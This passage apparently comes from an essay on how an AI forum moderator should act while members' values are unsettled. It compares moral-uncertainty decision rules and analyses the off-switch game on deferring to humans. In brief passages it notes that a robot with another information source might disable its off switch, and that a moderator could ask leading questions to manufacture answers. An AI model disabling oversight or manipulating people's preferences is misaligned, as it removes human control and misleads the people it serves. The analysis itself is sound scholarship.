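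The third row of the table shows a more basic difficulty. The ensemble separates a hard choice from a tie, but it can't by itself separate a hard choice from ignorance. If the members have settled on 0.4 and the developer doesn't know it, she might reasonably build the same five models, and they would conflict in the same way. Wang sees the distinction between hard choices and ignorance as the main difference between his proposal and robust optimisation, an engineering method that also works with ranges of weights but assumes that one of them is correct. The two methods do differ in what the range means, but the developer has to learn from the members whether her range contains weights they accept or her own guesses about a weight they have already chosen.

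Asking members directly may not be enough. Wang doubts that surveys could just add a box for hard choices, because most people don't distinguish hard choices from indifference or uncertainty without some training. Having experts answer instead would make the answers less representative. Members' verdicts on easier posts might be a better source, since people answer easy comparisons much more consistently than difficult ones.

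For example, suppose the members firmly agree to remove a post when removal loses 45 points of openness and gains 55 of protection. That verdict rules out every weight on openness above 0.55. If they also agree to leave up a post when removal would lose 65 points of openness and gain 35 of protection, they rule out every weight below 0.35. They need not have discussed any numbers.

With the range narrowed to 0.35 to 0.55, the note scores higher than both other actions at every weight, though by only 1.5 points at either end. The members have therefore settled what to do about the herbal extract without settling exactly how much openness counts, and the moderator can add the note. But the result also depends on the scores. If the volunteers had given the note 57 points for protection instead of 60, removal would win at 0.35 and the choice would again depend on the weight, so the moderator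 needs to record its uncertainty about the scores as well as the weights.

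## How to choose while values remain unsettled

The members' verdicts on easier posts may not narrow the range of admissible weights enough to settle what to do. Suppose the range still runs from 0.3 to 0.7 when another post about the herbal extract arrives at night and nobody is awake to consult. The moderator needs a rule for choosing an action while the weight is unsettled.

Philosophers have studied such rules mostly for moral uncertainty, where a person divides her credence, or degree of belief, among several moral theories. In the forum example, each openness weight takes the place of a theory, and its probability is a forecast of whether the members will adopt it. For simplicity, suppose the developer considers only three weights.

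| Action | Score at 0.3 (probability 0.3) | Score at 0.5 (probability 0.3) | Score at 0.7 (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 44 | 60 | 76 |
| Add a note | 63 | 65 | 67 |
| Remove | 66 | 50 | 34 |

### Follow the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to find the likeliest view and do what it recommends. Philosophers call it My Favourite Theory. In the forum's notation, the moderator chooses the action $a$ with the highest score

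$$S_{w^*}(a), \quad \text{where } w^* \text{ is the weight with the highest probability}$$

Here $w^*$ is 0.7, so the moderator leaves the post up. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. The rule also doesn't require comparing one view's scores with another's.

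The usual objection to acting on the most probable view is that it ignores how much is at stake. If the members end up at 0.7, adding a note will have lost them 9 points, but if they end up at 0.3, leaving the post up will have lost them 22. Gustafsson thinks this objection fails unless someone can show that a point on one view is worth as much as a point on another.

The rule's result also depends on how finely one divides the views. If the developer splits the 0.7 view into 0.65 and 0.75, with a probability of 0.2 each, neither is the favourite, because 0.3 and 0.5 are now the most likely weights. The moderator may then remove the post or add a note, but may not leave it up. Gustafsson proposes counting two views as one only if they will certainly never disagree about what to do. This would make 0.65 and 0.75 separate views, since they will eventually disagree about some post. The principle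 gives a definite answer, but the 40% of probability near 0.7 then has no effect on the choice.

Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory with Torpman in 2014, but has since rejected it because of a problem with plans that needs no comparison between views. His own example gives the agent different options depending on what it learns. The forum's three actions produce the same problem without that complication:

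1. The moderator begins with a 50% credence in each of 0.3 and 0.7. A survey due tomorrow will raise one of them to 60%, and either result is equally likely.
2. If the survey favours 0.7, the rule will have the moderator leave posts up. If it favours 0.3, the rule will have it remove them.
3. Suppose the members are in fact going to adopt 0.7. The survey then has a 60% chance of favouring 0.7, so the plan's expected score is $0.6 \times 76 + 0.4 \times 34 = 59.2$. Adding a note whatever the survey shows would score 67.
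4. Suppose they are going to adopt 0.3. The plan's expected score is $0.6 \times 66 + 0.4 \times 44 = 57.2$, and always adding a note would score 63.

So unless the survey would raise one view's probability to about 79% or more, the moderator can tell beforehand that following its favourite view will do worse than always adding a note, whichever of the two views the members adopt. A defender of this approach could have the moderator fix its plan before the survey and stick to it, but the moderator would then sometimes have to act against its favourite view.

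### Maximise expected choiceworthiness

The main rival takes every view into account. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory recommends an action, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighting each theory by its credence:

$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i \, S_{w_i}(a)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of weight $w_i$. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes this as the standard rule in the literature and builds on the framework in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). On the forum, leaving the post up scores $0.3 \times 44 + 0.3 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 76 = 61.6$, adding a note scores 65.2 and removing the post scores 48.4. So the moderator adds a note, although that is the best action at only one of the three weights.

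Scores change linearly with the weight, so only the average weight matters, and a moderator certain that the weight was 0.52 would make the same choice. Even so, maximising the expected score requires a much higher probability of 0.7 than My Favourite Theory does before it favours leaving posts up. If 0.3 and 0.5 stay equally likely, the probability of 0.7 has to pass 57% under the expected-score rule, but only a third under My Favourite Theory.

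### Comparing value across views

The expected-score rule adds points from different views, but it isn't obvious that those points are on the same scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of two theories, one measured in units of utility and the other in millionths of a unit. The second theory's numbers would be so large that it would dominate every decision.

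This problem also arises on the forum, even though every view uses the same two scores and the two weights always add up to 1. The members never decided that the weights must add up to 1. The developer could instead fix the weight on protection at 1 and say how many points of protection a point of openness is worth. The three views would then put weights of 0.43, 1 and 2.33 on openness. Each view would rank the actions as before, and the probabilities would be the same, but leaving the post up would now have an expected score of 156.2 and adding a note 155.3, so the moderator would leave the post up.

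The new units reverse the result because they scale up the 0.7 view's scores more than the others. If the developer kept the original units and multiplied that view's scores by $k$, leaving the post up would win whenever $k$ was greater than 2.

Gustafsson compares the problem to exchanging currencies without an exchange rate. Moral theories typically include no rule for converting their units into another theory's, and the obvious conversions can give absurd results. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism by the mean. If one unit of each counts the same, the average theory will hardly ever affect a decision, because most actions change the total by far more than they change the average. Eckersley adds that a rate chosen to suit today's population could stop working if technology made a much larger population possible.

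One response is variance normalisation, which gives every view the same spread. It subtracts a view's average score from each of its scores and divides the results by the scores' standard deviation. On the forum this gives expected scores of 0.66 for the note, 0.04 for leaving the post up and −0.70 for removal, whatever units the developer started with. However, the three actions originally score between 50 and 65 at 0.5, and between 34 and 76 at 0.7. If those differences mean anything, much less is at stake at 0.5, and normalisation removes that distinction. Gustafsson also argues that variance normalisation and the Borda rule, like My Favourite Theory, can lead to plans that are worse on every view.

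The forum's developer probably has a better basis for comparison than someone weighing utilitarianism against Kant's ethics. The developer could ask the volunteers whether wrongly removing a post in an open forum is about as bad as wrongly leaving one up in a protective forum. Answering would require another value judgment, which they might find as hard as the original question.

Comparing views also makes fanaticism possible. Szabo and Modgil call an outcome fanatical when a theory with very little credence has an outsized effect. Suppose the developer gives a 1% probability to a view on which exposing anyone to an unproven remedy is a grave wrong. On that view, removal scores 90 and both other actions score −5,000. After the other probabilities are scaled down to total 99%, the expected score is about 49 for removal, 15 for the note and 11 for leaving the post up. The moderator removes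 the post because of a view the developer considers almost certainly mistaken. Capping the scores would prevent this, but it would also understate a real catastrophe, and choosing the cap requires another judgment about how views compare.

### Bargaining and the moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that a parliament makes the decision, in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He presented the idea, which came from joint work with Toby Ord, as a somewhat underspecified metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, made it more specific by adding a voting rule called proportional chances, under which an action's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

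Of 100 delegates on the forum, 30 would favour removing the post, 30 the note and 40 leaving the post up. If they all voted for their first choice, the chances of these actions would be 30%, 30% and 40%. The 0.3 delegates would expect a score of 56.3 from this lottery and 63 from the note. The scores would be 58.5 and 65 for the 0.5 delegates, and 60.7 and 67 for the 0.7 delegates. All three groups do better with the note, so they have reason to agree to vote for it, which would make it certain to be chosen.

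The delegates need a way to hold one another to the deal. If everyone else votes for the note, the 40 openness delegates can raise their expected score from 67 to 70.6 by switching their votes back to leaving the post up. A parliament without binding agreements could therefore end up with the lottery that everybody wanted to avoid.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the decision as a bargain between parts of the agent, each committed to a different theory. They use a version of the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in general. With probabilities as bargaining power, it selects the action that maximises

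$$\prod_i \big(S_{w_i}(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

among the actions that give every view at least $d_i$, the score it would get if the talks failed. Multiplying all of one view's scores by ten, including its $d_i$, multiplies every action's product by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change. The method therefore needs no exchange rate between views.

Bargaining does require a fallback in case the talks fail. If the fallback is the lottery, a note is the only action that improves on it for every view, with gains of 6.7, 6.5 and 6.3 points, so the moderator adds a note. If the fallback is for the moderator to do nothing, any change is a loss for the 0.7 view, so its delegates refuse every offer and the post stays up. The developer has to choose the fallback, and that choice can decide the policy. Eckersley remarks that parliamentary schemes still contain a version of the exchange-rate problem,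 and in the forum example it arises in the choice of fallback.

The method also can't respond to differences in stakes when there are only two actions and the views disagree about them. Any gain for one side is then a loss for the other, and the formula can't compare their sizes. When there are more decisions to make, delegates can trade. The protective delegates might give way on posts criticising hospitals, which matter little to them, in return for stricter treatment of posts about medication. The result therefore depends on whether the delegates bargain over one kind of post or over the moderator's whole set of policies.

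In an early abstract of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judged bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness overall. In the abstract published in 2024, they called the comparison an open question. They found that bargaining has many of the advantages people had hoped for, but so does a version of expected choiceworthiness that uses the structure of each theory's own scores to set exchange rates between theories, as variance normalisation does.

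An online AI safety textbook, in a section also called *Moral Uncertainty*, suggests that AI systems could simulate a moral parliament. It claims that this would encourage compromise, adapt to changing values and make the system's reasoning easier to inspect. The forum's numbers support the claim about compromise. Volunteers could follow the reasoning only if the delegates' bargains were simple enough to read.

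### Minimise the largest regret

The rules so far need a probability for each view, and the developer may have no good basis for one. A developer who knows only the range can look at regret instead, which is how far an action falls short of the best available action at a given weight. The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \; \max_{0.3 \le w \le 0.7} \Big( \max_b S_w(b) - S_w(a) \Big)$$

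Because each score changes linearly with the weight, an action's largest regret occurs at one end of the range, so the developer needs to check only two weights.

| Action | Regret at 0.3 | Regret at 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Add a note | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Remove | 0 | 42 | 42 |

The moderator adds a note, which can't fall more than 9 points short.

The rule's weakness is that its choice depends so heavily on the ends of the range. Suppose one member convinces the others not to rule out a weight of 0.9. At that weight, leaving the post up scores 92 and adding a note scores 69, so the note's largest regret rises to 23. The largest regret for leaving the post up is still 22, so the moderator switches to that option, even if everybody thinks 0.9 is extremely unlikely.

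Minimising regret also requires comparing views, even though it doesn't use probabilities. The rule treats 22 points at 0.3 as worse than 9 points at 0.7. If the developer tripled the scores at 0.7, the note's largest regret would become 27, and the moderator would again leave the post up. The rule suits the forum best if the members have thought carefully about where the range ends and accept that points are comparable across views.

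### Exclude only what no admissible weight supports

A more cautious rule removes only the actions that no admissible weight would recommend, and so keeps what Levi calls the E-admissible ones:

$$\{a : S_w(a) \ge S_w(b) \text{ for every } b, \text{ at some } w \in W\}$$

Suppose the moderator could also lock a thread against replies, and locking scores 40 for openness and 70 for protection. Its combined score is 61 when openness has a weight of 0.3 and 49 when the weight is 0.7. The note scores higher throughout that range, so the rule excludes locking. But the rule still allows all three original actions, so the moderator still has to choose among them.

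If the moderator chooses freely among the three options for each post, it can make a pair of choices that no admissible weight supports, even though some admissible weight supports each choice alone. Suppose it leaves up one of two identical posts and removes the other. The pair scores $(20 + 80w) + (90 - 80w) = 110$ at every weight, while adding a note to both would score at least 126 at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Tossing a coin between leaving a post up and removing it has the same defect, since it averages 55 points a post and a note would score at least 63. The rule should therefore apply to policies for a whole class of posts. This excludes the inconsistent policies but leaves three consistent ones: always leave up, always add a note and always remove.

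The moderator needs a second test to choose among these admissible options. Levi allowed considerations such as an option's worst result. The worst score in the range is 44 for leaving the post up, 63 for the note and 34 for removal, so the moderator would choose the note. This test also compares points across weights, so someone who rejected such comparisons would have no reason to accept it.

Leaving comparisons open also has limits. In the volunteers' voting cycle, removal beat the note, the note beat leaving the content up, and leaving it up beat removal. Eckersley proves that a developer can't break the cycle by treating just one of those results as undecided. If the moderator accepts that removal beats the note and that the note beats leaving the content up, consistency requires it to rank removal above leaving the content up, so it has to treat at least two of the three comparisons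 as open.

Wang considers a more ambitious method, in which an AI agent resolves a hard choice by revising its own objectives until it prefers one option, much as people do when they deliberate. Wang argues that no known technology lets an agent do this with the autonomy people have, because humans still design the process that governs the revision. Wang is also unsure whether this ability is desirable, since an agent that can change its objectives may change them for the worse. The method would also leave the forum's members as undecided as before, because a moderator that made itself prefer protection would settle only its own priorities.

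### Experiments with learning agents

Ecoffet and Lehman built two voting rules for moral uncertainty into reinforcement-learning agents and tested them in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit $X$ people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one person. In their scoring, utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only the people the agent harms by intervening.

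The first rule, Nash voting, gives each theory a sub-agent with an equal budget of votes, which are weighted by the theory's credence. Each sub-agent learns to spend its votes to its own advantage. In the basic trolley problem, both sub-agents spent all their votes on their preferred action, so the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know how many people the second would involve, the sub-agents learned to save votes, and the number of people had some effect on the outcome.

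Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track (scores of −1 for utilitarianism and −4 for deontology), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−$X$ and 0). Diverting the trolley is a sensible compromise if $X$ is large and the credences in the two theories are close, but apart from minor glitches the agent never chose it. The agent sometimes chose it after training in which the sub-agents didn't know which theory they were competing against, which suggests that tactical voting partly caused the failure.

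The second rule, variance voting, normalises the theories' scores and adds them up in proportion to credence. It responded to the number of people and readily found the compromise. But it went wrong when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. This action is never the best option under either theory, yet adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. With five people on the track and only these three actions, normalisation shrinks utilitarianism's four-point gap in favour of diverting the trolley to about 0.03, because most of the spread in its scores comes from doomsday. Deontology's one-point gap in favour of doing nothing shrinks only to about 0.22.

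Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to Arrow's theorem on voting. The theorem shows that a deterministic system can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless it is a dictatorship, in which one predetermined voter always decides. My Favourite Theory meets both conditions only because it lets the most likely view always decide. A developer who wants more than one view to count must decide which failure would do less damage. For the forum, it would be hard to defend changing the moderator's policy because somebody had added a button that nobody would press.

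The researchers wrote the moral scores for these toy worlds themselves, so the experiments show how the rules behave once the scores exist, but not how to obtain them. Ecoffet and Lehman's method of training an agent across a wide range of credences could be useful to the forum, because it lets the agent's designer change the credences later without retraining it.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) extends the setting to a system that plans sequences of actions while tracking several moral considerations, each with its own measure of moral worth. The paper excludes policies that involve chance, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. This restriction would rule out proportional chances voting unless the delegates always reached a deal.

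Szabo and Modgil instead let the credence in a theory depend on which action is being evaluated. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that dozens of people may need. The robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rule to help anyone in immediate danger. Because it can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, one of their formulas cuts the credence in utilitarianism to about 13% when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but leaves it at 60% for saving the patient.

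These adjustments can lead the robot to choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In another example, two forms of utilitarianism score the insulin at 1 and 4 and the patient at 0 and 3, so both rank the insulin higher. But the adjustment gives the second, higher-scoring theory 87% of the credence for the patient and only 40% for the insulin, so the patient gets the higher weighted score, 2.61 to 2.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault. But it seems to be a reason not to adjust credences action by action. The robot's uncertainty about the blockade is factual, so it could lower its estimate of how many people the insulin will save without becoming less confident in utilitarianism.

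### Following the norms of a role

The members may disagree about these rules as much as they do about the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the normative standards of its social role instead of anyone's preferences. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job should meet standards specific to that job. Everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are a poor target for a system with broad duties because they change and depend on context. They also argue that agreeing on standards handles contested values better than adding up preferences, since different systems can follow different norms.

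The volunteers would ask what a good moderator of a health forum does. They might quickly agree that a good moderator treats similar posts alike, tells authors why it has acted, doesn't pose as a doctor, and immediately removes any post telling diabetics to stop taking insulin. These norms rule out deciding posts by coin toss and removing them without explanation, and the volunteers could adopt them without mentioning weights.

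Wang replies that role norms can produce hard choices too. A good moderator lets members speak freely and also looks after the vulnerable, and these norms conflict over the herbal extract just as openness and protection did. Wang concludes that incommensurability blocks the proposal. Wang is right that role norms won't eliminate hard choices, but the conclusion is too strong, because a role can also include norms for what to do when its other norms conflict. The volunteers might agree that, while they have no policy on a kind of post, the moderator should add a note and tell the author that the decision is provisional. They would then have adopted their own decision rule, instead of having a developer choose between expected scores and regret for them.

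Wang also worries that alternatives to preferences rely more on experts and so are less democratic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by requiring stakeholders to agree on the standards, but agreement may be hard to reach. A provisional note leaves the post readable, so a member who puts protection first could object that a reader may stop taking her pills before the volunteers decide.

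## When to ask, defer or wait

Besides adding a provisional note, the moderator can put off a verdict in three other ways. It can defer, which here means proposing an action and letting a volunteer approve or block it. It can ask the members what they value and then decide, or it can wait until they have a policy. A good mathematical argument supports deferring and asking, but it assumes that the people consulted know what they want.

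### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed deferring as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to her, where $U$ may be positive or negative, and it has three moves:

- Act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene. She gets $U$.
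- Switch itself off. She gets 0.
- Propose the action and wait. She either lets the robot go ahead, and gets $U$, or switches it off, and gets 0.

The human knows $U$, although she couldn't write down her values in full for the robot to follow. If she is rational, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and blocks it when $U$ is negative. The robot's gain from deferring is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

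which is the expected value of the better of acting and not acting, minus the better of the two expected values. A robot that doesn't defer must make one choice to cover every value $U$ might have, whereas the human chooses once she knows which it is. So $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad for her.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of $6 - 4 = 2$. If the robot defers, the human allows the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad one, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, which is 4 more than acting at once.

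This gain exists only because her decision depends on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would amount to choosing randomly between acting and not acting, which can't be better than the better of the two. The gain also requires the robot to be uncertain. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and loses if there is any chance she will block it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make systems uncertain about their objectives, but no more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In their simulations, a robot with exaggerated doubts deferred more readily but did less for the human, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

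They also acknowledge that in their model the robot's only source of information about the human's values is her decision. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. On the forum, for example, a moderator that could predict the volunteers' views from old posts would have less reason to leave a decision to them.

### Deferring to people who may be wrong

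Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

which is less than the 2 from acting at once if $e$ is above 0.4. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot is more than 50% confident that the action is good, it should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% confident should not defer to someone who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to press a big red button.

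Their own model of error is more forgiving than a fixed error rate. The probability that the human allows the action is $\sigma(U/\beta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula and $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. She therefore makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_U^2$, the gain from deferring is

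$$\Delta = \sigma_U^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions respond to what is at stake. The second is the value her interventions would lose if they were unrelated to $U$. But a volunteer who is torn over a post may not decide any more consistently when more is at stake, since she may be torn because openness and protection both matter a lot to her.

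Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any belief about $U$ and any pattern of error. They showed that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average value when it is good ($u^+$) and when it is bad ($u^-$), and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case ($r^+$ and $r^-$). Deferring is worth

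$$p\, r^+ u^+ + (1-p)(1 - r^-)\, u^-$$

This is the formula in their proof. The theorem as printed has $r^-$ where it should have $1 - r^-$.

The formula accounts separately for blocking a good action and allowing a bad one, which a single error rate combines. Suppose the action is still worth +10 with probability 0.6, but now −30 with probability 0.4, so not acting is better than acting. One volunteer blocks 40% of good actions and every bad one, and deferring to her is worth 3.6. Another allows every good action but also 40% of the bad ones, and deferring to her is worth 1.2. The moderator does better to defer to the cautious volunteer, even though she is wrong 24% of the time and the lenient one only 16%.

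Wängberg and colleagues say that the human knows her utility function "by definition". That is reasonable if her only difficulty is describing or acting on her values, but it doesn't fit someone whose values are unsettled. In the kidney studies, people departed from their usual answers to contested questions roughly 10–20% of the time. If the usual answer were always right, an error rate of 20% would still make deferring worth 4 in the original example, so wavering alone needn't defeat the argument for deferring. But a volunteer may have no usual answer, or have one only because of how somebody first asked her the question. Her error rate is then undefined, because there is no correct decision for her to depart from.

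One could instead compare her decision tonight with the policy that the members eventually adopt. The error rate $e$ then has a meaning, and it might be low for a volunteer who knows the forum well. But if the choice is hard and the members never commit to a policy, neither decision is a mistake and deferring yields no information.

The moderator may still have a good reason to defer, since it can't make the kind of commitment Chang describes on the volunteers' behalf. This reason concerns who should decide rather than who is better informed, and it holds only if the volunteers actually decide. A volunteer who approves whatever the moderator proposes, forty times an evening, probably hasn't committed herself to anything.

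### What an answer is worth

A moderator that asks a question keeps the decision and can treat the answer as evidence. With the forum's three possible weights, adding a note had the highest expected score, at 65.2. If the moderator could learn the true weight first, it would remove the post at 0.3, add a note at 0.5 and leave the post up at 0.7, for an expected score of

$$0.3 \times 66 + 0.3 \times 65 + 0.4 \times 76 = 69.7$$

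The answer is therefore worth 4.5 points a post, and no other information about the weight could be worth more. The calculation is the same as in the off-switch game, but with three actions instead of two.

An easier question can provide most of that value. If the members say only whether the weight is 0.7, the moderator leaves the post up when they say yes and adds a note when they say no. The moderator's expected score is then 68.8, so this yes-or-no answer is worth 3.6 points. It also makes sense to ask about a class of posts rather than each post separately. An answer that covers 200 similar posts could be worth up to 900 points, and the volunteers need to give it only once.

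Mistaken answers reduce these figures quickly. Suppose the members report the wrong weight 30% of the time, and are equally likely to name either of the other two. A moderator that always followed their answer would score 64.6 on average, which is worse than if it had never asked. A moderator that allowed for mistakes would score 66.6, because it would add a note even when the members reported a weight of 0.3, since removal scores so badly if that report is wrong. So, apart from the burden of asking, a question never lowers the expected score, but only if the moderator is willing to overrule the members' answer.

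The calculation also assumes that asking the question doesn't affect the weight. If members form a preference while they answer, the 30%, 30% and 40% depend on the question's wording, so they are no longer probabilities of something the question reveals. For example, a developer could find a wording that always produces the answer 0.7. The moderator would then leave the post up and score 76, so the question would seem to be worth 10.8 points, more than twice as much as a true answer. But nobody would have learned anything, and the score would be higher only because the wording produced the weight at which the best action scores highest.

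A moderator that maximised this score and could word its own questions would have an incentive to ask leading questions. Carroll's work on changeable reward functions raises the same problem. A developer can check for it by randomly assigning members different wordings of a question. If the answers vary with the wording, the developer should ignore the 4.5 points when deciding whether to ask. The developer may still want to ask the question to get members thinking, but should then judge it by whether it helps them think well.

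### Helping someone who is still learning

People sometimes do have preferences that they can discover only by trying things. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, modelled how a robot could help such a person. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among options called arms, like the levers on a row of slot machines, without knowing their average rewards. The player has to balance trying unfamiliar arms against using the one that has done best. In the assistive version, each round runs as follows:

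1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards she has seen.
2. The robot sees her suggestion, but has never seen any rewards, and pulls either that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what the reward was.

If the human already knows what she likes and suggests the best arm more often than any other, the robot can help her simply by pulling the arm she has suggested most often. The total reward they can expect to miss then stays finite however long they play. In the ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, every strategy has losses that keep growing at least logarithmically for some sets of rewards.

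The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose a volunteer knows from long experience that leaving posts up satisfies her 6 out of 10. Adding notes would satisfy her 8 out of 10 on average, but the first note she tries draws a furious reply, and she rates it 2. She goes back to leaving posts up, and the moderator copies her most frequent choice, so neither of them ever tries a note again. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair like this can get stuck on the worse option forever. The volunteer might have got stuck by herself too, but the moderator doesn't try to help her, because her repeated choices look exactly like a settled preference.

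Their remedy is for the robot to try every arm occasionally, at a steadily decreasing rate, and otherwise to pull the one she suggests most. The average loss per round then falls towards zero, as long as she most often suggests the arm that has done best so far. In a variant, the robot either acts or lets her act. Under a strategy designed for someone still learning her preferences, the robot first explored on her behalf, then observed what she chose, and then used what it had found out. A strategy designed for someone who already knew her preferences had no exploration stage.

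They also found that people who learn better are not always easier to help. Suppose every reward is either good or bad, and the person repeats an arm after a good reward and switches after a bad one. Alone, she would never stop choosing bad arms, because even the best arm sometimes gives a bad reward and makes her switch. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each of her suggestions, so together they can do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly. A volunteer who complains immediately about a bad note may similarly be more useful to the moderator than one who keeps quiet and chooses sensibly.

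The model assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward, so the person has something definite to discover, which is close to Plott's view of preferences. But if the volunteer would come to value either adding notes or removing posts after a few weeks of it, the best arm depends on which one the moderator tries first.

To explore, the moderator must also sometimes override the volunteer and try policies on real readers. She may not mind if it tests a note under a post about ginger tea, but it shouldn't leave up a post that tells diabetics to stop their insulin just to see how she reacts.

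### Keeping options open

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later. In their classic paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the future benefits are uncertain and nobody can restore the area afterwards. Someone who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving it will be too ready to develop, even if they don't mind risk, because the comparison ignores the chance to learn more before choosing.

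Suppose the company that hosts the forum offers to delete its archive of posts about remedies. Deleting it will be worth 10 points a year if the members eventually favour protection and −8 points a year if they favour openness. The members will decide within a year, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The volunteers could instead hide the archive, which has the same effects as deletion but is reversible.

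| Policy | Expected points, year 1 | Expected points, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep for a year, then decide | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Hide now, then decide | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Deletion has a positive expected value in both years but is still the worst of the three policies. Hiding the archive, which the forum can undo, does better than waiting. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to prefer reversible actions, but not by itself a reason to do nothing.

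The benefit of waiting depends on the members reaching a decision. If the probability that they do so within the year is $q$, and the volunteers delete the archive if they don't, then keeping it for a year is worth $5q + (1 - q) = 1 + 4q$ points. That is better than deleting it now only if $q$ is above a quarter. For a forum that has been promising a policy for five years, $q$ may be lower than that. Waiting also takes the volunteers' time, because they have to keep track of the undecided cases as they pile up.

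This reasoning is harder to apply when waiting can also do permanent harm. If the moderator leaves tonight's herbal-extract post up, a reader may stop taking her pills. Option value seems to favour hiding the post until morning, since the moderator can restore it then, but the new member who finally found the courage to write it may see that it has gone and never come back. The volunteers have to judge which permanent loss would be worse, so they still have to weigh openness against protection. Reversibility helps most when everyone agrees that one of the actions can be undone.

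David Kreps studied uncertainty about one's own future tastes in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Someone booking a restaurant may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one of them, because she doesn't know which she will want on the night. Kreps imposed two main conditions. An extra option never makes a menu worse, and if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one doesn't improve that either. He proved that someone who meets these conditions chooses among menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and expected to pick her favourite item under whichever one she turned out to have:

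$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{a \in M} u_s(a)$$

Here $V(M)$ is the value of menu $M$, and $u_s(a)$ is the value of item $a$ under taste $s$. The value $u_s(a)$ already reflects how likely taste $s$ is.

The forum's three weights can serve as the possible future tastes. Adding a note is the best single action, and a moderator that can only add notes is worth 65.2 points a post. A moderator that can only leave posts up or remove them is worth more, at 68.2 points, provided that the members settle the weight before it has to act. A moderator with all three actions is worth 69.7 points, so a developer choosing software for an undecided forum has a reason to pay for more options than the forum currently needs.

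Kreps's condition that extra options never hurt is easy to doubt. Someone trying to give up sugar may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. Commitment can also require giving up options. If the members come to stand by protection, they may want to make it hard for next year's volunteers to drop the policy, and would then see flexibility as a drawback.

### What developers' guidelines say

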